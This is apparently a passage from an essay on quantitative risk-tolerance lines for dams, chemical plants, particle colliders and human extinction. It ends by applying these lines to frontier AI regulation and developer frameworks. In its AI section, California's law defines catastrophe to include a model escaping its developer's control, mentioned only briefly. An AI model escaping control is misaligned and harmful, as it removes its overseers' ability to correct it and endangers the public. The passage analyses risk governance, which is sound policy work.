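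The Australian National Committee on Large Dams levelled off the line even earlier. In its 2003 guidelines, the limit for existing dams fell to once in 100,000 years at 100 deaths and stayed there for higher death tolls. The committee regarded this as the lowest risk that engineers could realistically assure with the knowledge and technology of the time.

All these lines set the same limit at 100 deaths but differ widely at 1,000.

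| Deaths | Hong Kong installations | Bureau of Reclamation dams | FERC dams | Existing Australian dams (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | once in 100,000 years | once in 100,000 years | once in 100,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 | once in a billion years | once in a million years | once in a million years, with review of rarer failures | once in 100,000 years |
| 10,000 | once in a billion years | once in a million years | once in a million years, with review of rarer failures | once in 100,000 years |

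A level line has an exponent of zero, so the death toll no longer affects the permitted frequency. A Reclamation dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people meets the guideline at 0.001 expected deaths a year, while one whose failure would kill 100,000 can meet it at 0.1. The bureau states that a possible failure with extreme loss of life merits scrutiny beyond the basic guideline, and that the case for practicable improvements grows with the death toll.

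### Whether to ignore very small probabilities

A frequency floor rests on the idea that some probabilities are too small to matter. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, since a healthy 56-year-old has about that chance of dying within the next day and does not worry about it. On a criterion line, a floor limits how far analysts must extend their calculations. If they leave out everything below the floor, it can also prevent the infinite totals that arise on a line without an end.

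In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the legal scholar Matthew Adler argued that such cut-offs would have no justification if policymakers were fully rational. They would multiply the small probability by the large loss and compare the result with the cost of prevention. If a £1,000 valve prevented a 1 in 10 million chance of 100,000 deaths, it would prevent 0.01 expected deaths, at £100,000 per death prevented. That is far below the British value of £1.65 million per death, so the valve would be worth buying even though the accident is extremely unlikely.

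A cut-off also treats accidents of almost equal likelihood very differently, even when the less likely one would kill far more people. With a floor of one in a million a year, a regulator would have to consider a 1,000-death accident at 1.01 in a million but could ignore a 100,000-death accident at 0.99 in a million.

Small probabilities also add up. If 100 dams each had a failure frequency just below one in a million a year, one of them would fail about once in 10,000 years. If each failure killed 10,000 people, the dams together would cause about one expected death a year, yet a regulator who assessed each dam separately would find them all below the floor. Hong Kong's requirement to combine rare accidents solves this problem within a site but not across the city.

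Adler allowed that real policymakers' limited time and ability to calculate may justify some cut-offs, but thought it unclear which ones, or even how to identify them. The Bureau of Reclamation gives a practical reason of this kind. Without a floor, dams with a failure probability below one in a million would compete for money with dams that are much more likely to fail and easier to improve. Below that probability, the bureau considers it uneconomical to investigate or reduce the risk further.

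That may be true of many dams, but it depends on the death toll. Suppose one dam has a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 a year and two expected victims, while another has a probability of 5 in 10 million and 100,000 expected victims. The first dam exceeds the guideline and the second falls below it, even though the second has 0.05 expected deaths a year, 125 times the first dam's 0.0004. The first dam should still come first if engineers can repair it cheaply and can do almost nothing about the second. But they have to examine the second dam to find that out, so the bureau's instruction to look beyond the guideline is important.

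An analyst who never dismisses an accident as too unlikely can always imagine a less likely one with more deaths, and will have less and less evidence about its frequency. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe the general problem in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. A theory of choice must let tiny chances of enormous gains outweigh any sure benefit, sometimes pass up enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or accept rankings in which A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C. A frequency floor lets a safety agency finish its analysis, but doesn't solve this problem.

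### Where the thousand comes from

Some regulators may never have thought about larger accidents because a single plant can rarely kill more than about a thousand people. This does not explain a ban, because the Hong Kong government would not need a vertical line at 1,000 deaths if no plant there could kill that many. Larger accidents have also happened elsewhere. The toxic gas at Bhopal killed several thousand people, and in 1975 the collapse of the Banqiao dam and others in the Chinese province of Henan killed tens of thousands.

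The limits of estimation better explain why some of the lines stop. The Bureau of Reclamation bases most of its estimates of deaths from dam failures on about 60 past cases, none of which involved the rapid flooding of a very large city. It sometimes uses computer simulations to help fill the gap. This uncertainty is a good reason for FERC to examine the estimates for large accidents more closely, and the Australian committee cited the limits of knowledge as the reason for its floor. But the same uncertainty counts against Hong Kong's rule, because no records could confirm that an accident happens less than once in a billion years. Even 1,000 identical plants would average only one such accident in a million years.

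A thousand deaths could also be a moral threshold, the point at which an accident becomes a catastrophe, but regulators put this point in very different places. France refuses to approve a plant if an accident in any frequency class could expose more than ten people to conditions in its most dangerous zone, where toxic gas, for example, would kill at least 5 per cent of those exposed. FERC lists possible failures with more than 100 deaths among the concerns that dam owners should discuss with the public. Defenders of a threshold can reply that any exact number is somewhat arbitrary. Schaerlaekens makes a comparison with speed limits, which are the same for a racing driver and a poor one because common standards make decisions predictable. But if the start of a catastrophe is vague, the limit should become stricter gradually around 1,000 deaths rather than drop a thousandfold with one additional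 death.

For several of the lines, the number follows from simple arithmetic. A line C/N^α reaches a frequency floor f at a death toll of

N = (C / f)^(1/α)

| Line | C | α | Floor (f) | Death toll where they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Reclamation dams | 10⁻³ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| Dutch installations | 10⁻³ | 2 | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 |
| Existing Australian dams (2003) | 10⁻³ | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
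| Hong Kong installations, without the vertical line | 10⁻³ | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000,000 |

According to Hung and Lee, analysts in the Netherlands also leave out accidents with frequencies below the Dutch floor in the table. The first two lines end at 1,000 deaths because regulators chose round powers of ten for the line and the floor, and the two meet at that death toll. Nobody had to decide that 1,000 was a special number. If the Bureau of Reclamation had chosen a floor of one in 10 million, its line would have continued to 10,000 deaths.

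In Hong Kong, by contrast, the government chose the number itself. Without the vertical line, its limit would have kept falling gradually out to a million deaths. Regulators also borrow from one another, which helps a chosen number spread. FERC notes that dam safety guidelines are generally very similar and go back to the work of HSE and the Australian committee.

Convention and arithmetic account for the number, but the choice between a ban, a floor and a review seems to depend mainly on whether the people in charge have an alternative. In Rescher's theory, as Schaerlaekens presents it, an outcome is unacceptable only in comparison with the other options. Most of us would consider the loss of 50 people a catastrophe, but a general in the First World War would have considered it minor. A planner who can put a new chemical plant in an empty area has little reason to accept a chance of 1,000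 deaths, while the owner of an old dam above a city may have no comparable way to avoid it.

This also explains why a ban can work in Hong Kong but cause trouble in Flanders. In Hong Kong, present and future land use is studied before a hazardous installation opens, and the government has been willing to move depots. In Flanders, homes and workplaces grew up around existing plants, and by the time the authorities noticed that a site was close to the limit, they had few alternatives.

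## Extending the lines from thousands of deaths to billions

The formula C/N^α can also be applied to more than a thousand deaths. Setting N to the whole human population, about 8 billion, gives the maximum frequency at which an activity is allowed to kill everyone. The table shows this limit for the Dutch line, the British line and the flood committee's rule with k = 3 and β = 1. For such a rare event, the committee's rule reduces to 3N√p ≤ 100, where p is the yearly probability. The last two limits in the table are constant at high death tolls, so they need no calculation.

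| Limit | Calculation | Highest frequency a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch line, 10⁻³/N² | 10⁻³ ÷ (8 × 10⁹)² | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Flood rule | (100 ÷ (3 × 8 × 10⁹))² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| British line, 10⁻²/N | 10⁻² ÷ (8 × 10⁹) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Hong Kong's lowest limit | none | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| Bureau of Reclamation's floor | none | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |

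The British figure is equivalent to once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch figure is 80 billion times lower, although the two lines differ by a factor of only 10,000 at 1,000 deaths.

Extrapolation magnifies the effect of every choice that went into a line. Using an exponent of 2 instead of 1.2 made the Dutch limit 40 times stricter at 1,000 deaths and would make it 13 million times stricter at 8 billion.

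Dutch authorities also applied their line to one installation at a time, and HSE meant the British limit for a single major industrial site. The flood committee's formula reproduces the Dutch line for a country with 1,000 such installations. Britain had about 1,400 major industrial sites, and HSE doubted that its limit suited even a dam. If 1,400 sites around the world could each end humanity and each just met the British figure, the combined frequency would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

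The flood rule covers all the sites of one type in one country together. The Netherlands has about 17 million inhabitants, and the world has about 470 times as many. If the allowance of 100 deaths grew in proportion, it would become 47,000, and the permitted frequency of extinction would rise by a factor of 470², to 3.8 × 10⁻¹². Keeping the allowance at 100 deaths but using β = 0.01, the policy factor that TU Delft lists for living near a factory, would instead lower the frequency to 1.7 × 10⁻²¹. These two readings of the rule give frequencies that differ by a factor of about two billion.

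### The risk that nature already imposes

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of time humans have survived to limit how high the yearly risk of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and disease could be. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers this one-in-ten bound to 1 in 870,000.

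One objection is that nobody could look back on a history in which humans had died out, so our long survival might just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias and found that it hardly matters in most of them. If the risk had been high, the lucky survivors would probably have developed science early and would now look back on a short history. The bound fails only if a species almost never produces scientists until it is nearly 200,000 years old, which the team considers implausible.

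These figures are upper bounds, and the true natural risk may be much lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) separately estimates the yearly risk that a 10-kilometre asteroid wipes out humanity at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. Even the lower figure is 800 times the extended British limit and 64 trillion times the extended Dutch one.

Such limits may be stricter than the natural risk of the same harm, but Kent, a Cambridge physicist, argues that natural dangers do not normally entitle anyone to impose avoidable ones on others. He was responding to an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. He reports that people who made policy at two particle-physics laboratories, CERN and Brookhaven, discussed such a test. Almost everybody alive today will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000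 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many die anyway. Safety regulators already apply this principle to risks to individuals. The average Briton has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of dying in any year, yet HSE treats an industrial risk to a member of the public as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year.

The natural rate is more useful for deciding where to spend money. Over a million years, a man-made risk at the British limit would add about a one in a million chance of extinction, while an asteroid risk of 10⁻⁹ a year would add one in a thousand. Deflecting asteroids might therefore improve humanity's prospects more than reducing the man-made risk to the Dutch limit, which would barely change them. Kent notes that scientists are seriously considering how to deflect asteroids.

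### What an accident-free record can show

A regulator who adopted one of these limits would have to check whether an activity met it. If an accident has a yearly frequency p, the chance of t years without one is e^(−pt), which falls to 5 per cent when pt = 3. The regulator therefore needs about 3/p accident-free years to be 95 per cent confident that the frequency is below p. Confirming the British limit this way would take 2.4 trillion years, the flood rule 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years and the Dutch line 1.9 × 10²³ years. Humanity's whole history of 200,000 years, if accident-free, would show only that the frequency is below about 1 in 67,000 a year.

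Regulators of ordinary plants can pool records from many sites and learn from small accidents. The first accident to cause human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so any record people can read will show no such accident.

Engineers get around short records by testing components. Four independent barriers that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a trillion demands (10⁻¹²), and about 3,000 trials are enough to check each barrier. But if there is a one in a billion chance that a single cause, such as a fire or a shared design error, disables all four, the true probability is 1,000 times higher. No practical number of trials would reveal that cause.

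### When the analysis itself may be wrong

The alternative to a record is an argument that the catastrophe cannot happen or is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

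As with the overlooked fault at a chemical plant, the second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million.

Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is probably too low for most arguments. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though they know that lives depend on their arithmetic. Experts in the hard sciences also make errors when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapon designers expected their Castle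 Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

If the chance that the analysis is flawed is 1 in 1,000, an activity can meet the British limit only if the chance of extinction, given a flaw, is below about one in a billion. For the Dutch limit, that chance would have to be below 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰. Nobody can defend a number like that for a situation that, by assumption, the experts have misunderstood.

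One objection is that an error could just as well mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues answer that if an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since even dropping a pencil might destroy the world in some unknown way. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel.

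They also say the problem isn't hopeless, because adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. Taken literally, this means four independent arguments would meet the British limit and eight the Dutch one, if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and catastrophe follows only if all of them fail. In practice, arguments about one danger tend to share theories, data and authors. Even four truly independent arguments would be very hard to produce.

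### The collider that might have eaten the Earth

Physicists faced these problems before they started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, near New York, in 2000. Some people feared that colliding gold nuclei could create a strangelet, a clump of a hypothetical form of matter that might attract and convert ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the planet. Brookhaven's panel concluded that theory "firmly excluded" this, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts. The panel and a group of physicists at CERN, led by Alvaro de Rujula, also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and both groups used the survival of the Moon and the stars to calculate upper bounds on the risk.

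Kent multiplied these bounds by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Bound for ten years of RHIC | Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven panel, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| CERN group, main result | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Brookhaven panel, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |

The CERN group had called its bound "safe and stringent" and said it showed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But with a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the expected number of catastrophes over that time is one. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that even a bound as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error. The panel withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them.

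Kent asks whether the government would have authorised RHIC if the experiment were certain to kill exactly 120 people, and is sure that it would not. If losing everyone is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, as it is with any exponent of 1 or more, then the bound alone could not justify the experiment either. De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, but regulators calculate expected deaths for any chemical plant the same way.

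The 120 deaths are an upper bound, however, not an estimate. Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero, and is zero if current theory is right. The figure reflects how little the cosmic-ray evidence could prove by itself, and is no reason to think that RHIC was dangerous.

To find a sufficient bound, Kent started from British policy on nuclear waste, which limits the risk of an event that kills about five people to one in a million a year. Keeping expected deaths the same for an event that kills 6 billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. This is a criterion line with an exponent of 1, drawn through a stricter point than the British line for chemical sites. Kent then added future generations. If 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each over the next billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, about 10 million times the number of people alive today, and the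 limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. That is close to the extended Dutch figure, but Kent reached it by counting the people who would never live, not by squaring the number of deaths.

Kent accepts that these limits leave out the benefits of research, which might include a small chance of a discovery that saves many lives. Those benefits could justify taking a risk but do not make it negligible.

The cosmic-ray argument also had a gap. Ord and colleagues report that in 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that Earth's survival is weak evidence because no observer could have seen anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and obtained a bound of 10⁻¹² a year, just below the extended British limit. But the CERN group's analysis had about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong,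 far larger than any of the bounds. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls even a one in a million probability of error "alarmingly high" when the danger is global catastrophe, and recommends that one group of experts work only on finding flaws.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist put the probability of disaster at CERN's later and more powerful Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. That would easily satisfy the Dutch limit, but the estimate is only as reliable as the theory behind it. The safety analysis of black holes at this collider was more convincing because it had fallback arguments. Giddings and Mangano argued that such black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that made cosmic-ray versions detectable by their effects, and that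 dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars. Experience adds almost no reassurance, because by the 3/p rule, 25 years of collisions at RHIC without a catastrophe show only that the yearly risk is below about 12 per cent.

### The last one per cent

Even if regulators could verify these limits, an exponent might not express what makes extinction special. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

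No plausible exponent α makes the disutility function N^α consistent with Parfit's view. The table gives the badness of each step as a share of the badness of killing everyone.

| Exponent (α) | From peace to 99 per cent killed | From 99 to 100 per cent killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |

For the last step to be as bad as the first, α would have to be about 69. One accident with two deaths would then be as bad as 6 × 10²⁰ accidents with one death each.

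Parfit's reason is the loss of the future, not the size of the death toll. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. People who care about total happiness would regret losing nearly all the happiness there could have been, and people who care about science, art and justice would regret that the greatest achievements in those fields would never come.

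A regulator who shared this view could count each death once and add a separate term for the lost future. With Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives, going from 99 per cent killed to extinction is about 13 million times as bad as killing the 99 per cent, and the British line gives a limit of 10⁻¹⁹ a year for extinction. The limit for killing 99 per cent would stay near 10⁻¹² a year if the survivors were sure to recover fully.

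*Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe could end humanity even if some people survived it, because they might be unable to support themselves or have children. If a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity this way, the expected loss of future lives would be 10¹⁵, over 100,000 times the number killed. Alexandrie and Eden, whose work *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* discusses, make the related reply to Parfit that a disaster humanity survives can still change the size of every later generation. If it permanently halved the population, it would prevent half as many future lives as extinction would. The extra weight should therefore depend on how many future lives a disaster prevents, which cannot be worked out from the number of deaths.

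The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines everyone taking a pill that makes their own life as good as possible but leaves them infertile, so humanity ends when the last of them dies. The pill kills nobody, so N^α is zero for any positive α.

### Whether people who will never live can lose anything

Taking the pill is good for everyone who exists. If only existing people count, taking it harms no one, and the war that kills everyone is worse than the war that kills 99 per cent of people only because it kills 80 million more.

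Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends a more careful version of this position. In this version, future people who will exist count fully, so nobody may leave them a ruined world. But a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. Someone who is never born loses a happy life, but this loss doesn't count against the outcome because they never exist in it. Other things being equal, extinction is therefore neither better nor worse than survival.

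The philosopher Jeff McMahan disagrees. Most people think it is wrong to create a child whose life would contain only misery. McMahan argues that if that misery counts against creating the child, a happy child's happiness should count in favour of creating one. Roberts answers that the cases differ because the miserable child exists to suffer the loss, while the happy child who is never born does not. Roberts also worries that if extinction is the worst possible outcome, preventing it could justify making life much worse for people who exist.

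Future lives could be given some weight, but less than present ones. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, draw on a later argument of Parfit's that being born can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. Possible people could then have claims on us that differ from those of the living. Even if each of Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives counted only a millionth as much as a present one, together they would count 12 times as much as everyone alive. But the number of future lives is very uncertain. If humanity faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year from other causes, it could expect only another 1,000 years and about 10¹¹ lives. At a millionth each, those would count as much as 100,000 present lives.

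Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the idea that humanity has value in itself, which would be a reason to preserve it that does not depend on counting lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, but others will outlive them. On Frick's view, the last step, to extinction, could be the worst one even if few people would have lived afterwards. This view does not give a number for a criterion line, though, because someone would have to decide how many deaths the survival of humanity is worth.

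In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to make Parfit's comparison. They changed the smaller catastrophe from 99 to 80 per cent killed so that recovery would seem more plausible. Separate groups saw different versions. The table includes only people who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, and gives the share of each group who thought the last step, from 80 to 100 per cent killed, was worse than the first.

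| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survivors' descendants have a long and excellent future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about what most people think, at least at first. The majority's answer fits an exponent of 1 or 2 equally well, since killing 80 per cent of people still scores 64 per cent of the total when the deaths are squared. The minority's answer would need an exponent above 3.1, so those people were almost certainly thinking about the future rather than the death toll. The reminder doubled the size of the minority, which suggests that many respondents had not considered later generations. But half the British group and most of the American group still thought the first step was worse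 after reading it, so overlooking later generations does not explain the whole disagreement.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report that about two thirds of Americans and 70 per cent of Chinese respondents thought extinction within a century would be bad, while about a quarter of Americans thought it neither good nor bad. The median American said the chance of extinction this century would have to be 30 per cent before preventing it should become society's highest priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40 per cent. In another experiment, asking first about a danger to a city of a million people lowered the median from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but did not change how participants ranked extinction against healthcare or education. Even 9.5 per cent in a century is about one in 1,000 a year, roughly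 800 million times the extended British limit. These answers concern society's highest priority, however, and people may want regulators to forbid a risk at a much lower probability.

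## What extended lines would demand of AI developers

California and New York have passed laws that define an AI catastrophe by its death toll. Neither law sets a maximum frequency, so a regulator who wanted a criterion line for AI would probably have to borrow one from another industry. The regulator would then have to decide how far to extend it and whether it applies to a model, a company or the whole world.

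### Definitions with a lower bound and no scale

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers frontier models, general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis.

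New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its own approach to the most serious risks, reserves the term "severe harm" for disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. That version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging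 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

HSE's 2001 limit for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of one in 5,000 a year. The American laws give no frequency and use the word "material" instead. They also have no scale above the minimum, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people is in the same legal class as one that kills 8 billion. Developers in both states may use several tiers of thresholds, but these concern what a model can do, not how many people it could kill. California's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers the law applies to, but it doesn't have to review the minimum death toll.

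The phrase "single incident" brings back the problem of deciding what counts as one accident. If a model helped ten separate poisoners kill 40 people each, 400 people would die, but no single incident would reach the minimum.

A minimum may be enough for the laws' purpose. They require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and follow their own plans. A regulator can enforce those duties without knowing whether a possible disaster would kill 100 people or a billion. But a developer with a limited safety budget cannot use the definition to decide how much more to spend on preventing the larger disaster.

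### Capabilities in place of frequencies

Beyond what the law requires, developers decide whether to release a model mainly by using capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the second if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention. A third-tier model might contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people or to a pandemic that kills a billion.

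In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Crossing that threshold required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards.

OpenAI also explains how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It considers the scale and probability of harm, adds safety margins, and records why the risk is acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. If the risk is too high, it does not release the model. But whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment", and the tiers include no yearly frequency for outsiders to compare with a criterion line.

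Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that emerging safety practices for frontier AI models often do not fit established risk management. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the cause is political, because no society has agreed on how much risk from AI it will tolerate and AI companies have set the tolerance themselves.

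In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for stating the acceptable probability and severity of harm directly. A model's capabilities are only a proxy for danger, since the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Without a common measure, a company could unknowingly accept a much greater chance of death from biological weapons than from cyberattacks. Setting a number in advance also makes it harder for managers to see an estimate and then decide that it was acceptable all along. Developers can still choose the cheapest way to meet that number.

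Koessler and colleagues also see serious problems with risk limits. There are few past incidents to learn from, and experts have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. A strict limit would also reward developers for low risk estimates. The researchers therefore recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and rely on those thresholds for most decisions.

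Suppose a regulator applies the British line, 10⁻²/N, to biological attacks carried out with help from one model. The line would then allow attacks that kill 1,000 or more people at most once in 100,000 years. If ten groups a year sought the model's help with such an attack and all got it, the model must not raise each group's chance of success by more than one in a million. If safeguards kept 99 per cent of those groups from getting help, the limit would rise to one in 10,000 for each group that still got it. A more capable model would need better safeguards. Under the Dutch line, 10⁻³/N², the limit with the same safeguards would be one in 100 million.

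Both figures are hard to test. If none of 300 volunteers in a trial completed the dangerous steps, the result would show only that their chance of success was below about 1 per cent. Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 volunteers. Developers therefore test proxies, such as whether a model can answer the questions a weapon maker would need to ask, and someone has to judge what the answers mean for the probability of an attack.

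A regulator who copied a limit from another industry would still have to choose which one. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ a year in British rules for transporting dangerous substances to 10⁻¹¹ a year in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Choosing one instead of the other would change the limit by a factor of 100,000, even before the regulator extended it beyond 1,000 deaths.

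### Comparing AI with the British and Dutch lines

To compare AI with the two lines, an analyst needs a yearly frequency for each death toll. Suppose, purely for illustration, that over the next 75 years there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, a 5 per cent chance of one that kills at least a million and a 1 per cent chance of one that kills everyone. If the danger is constant, a probability P over 75 years corresponds to a yearly frequency of

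F = −ln(1 − P) / 75

| | 1,000 or more deaths | 1 million or more deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance over 75 years | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Frequency a year | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| British limit (α = 1) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Frequency ÷ British limit | 300 | 68,000 | 110 million |
| Dutch limit (α = 2) | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |
| Frequency ÷ Dutch limit | 3 million | 680 billion | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ |

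The gap widens to the right because, between 1,000 and 8 billion deaths, the assumed frequency falls by a factor of 22 while the British limit falls by a factor of 8 million.

Even if the chance of extinction over 75 years were only one in a million, AI would still exceed the extended British limit by a factor of about 11,000. To meet the limit, the chance would have to be below about one in 11 billion, which nobody could demonstrate for any new technology.

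The figure in the table also depends on the assumption that the danger is constant. If AI becomes much more capable within a few years, most of the risk may fall in that period. If the whole 1 per cent fell within one decade, the frequency during that decade would be one in 1,000 a year, more than seven times the figure in the table. A limit on the 75-year average could hide this higher risk.

Limits on individual risk are simpler to apply, because they involve neither an exponent nor an extension. If AI has a 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ chance of killing everyone in a given year, each person has that chance of dying from it. This is slightly above HSE's upper limit for the public, 10⁻⁴ a year. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed the same limit for nuclear power.

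| Individual limit | Corresponding chance of extinction over 75 years |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ a year, HSE's upper limit for the public | 0.75% |
| 10⁻⁶ a year, HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risk | 0.0075%, or about 1 in 13,000 |

These limits would be the same if the deaths happened one at a time, so they give no extra weight to losing everyone at once or to losing all future generations. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths should regard them as the minimum a regulator could ask for. Yet the illustrative 1 per cent exceeds the first limit.

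### Whose limit it would be

HSE meant its limit for a single industrial site, but AI has no obvious equivalent of a site. A regulator could apply the line to each model, to each company or to all AI development together. The table shows how this choice changes the gap, assuming five developers with ten models each and the full British limit for every unit.

| Unit that receives the full limit | Gap at 1,000 deaths | Gap at 8 billion deaths |
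|---|---|---|
| The world | 300 | 110 million |
| Each of 5 companies | 60 | 21 million |
| Each of 50 models | 6 | 2.1 million |

For disasters with 1,000 deaths, the choice of unit accounts for much of the gap. If the limit applied to each model, developers would have to make AI six times safer, which better safeguards might achieve. For extinction, the choice makes little difference, because developers would still have to make AI millions of times safer.

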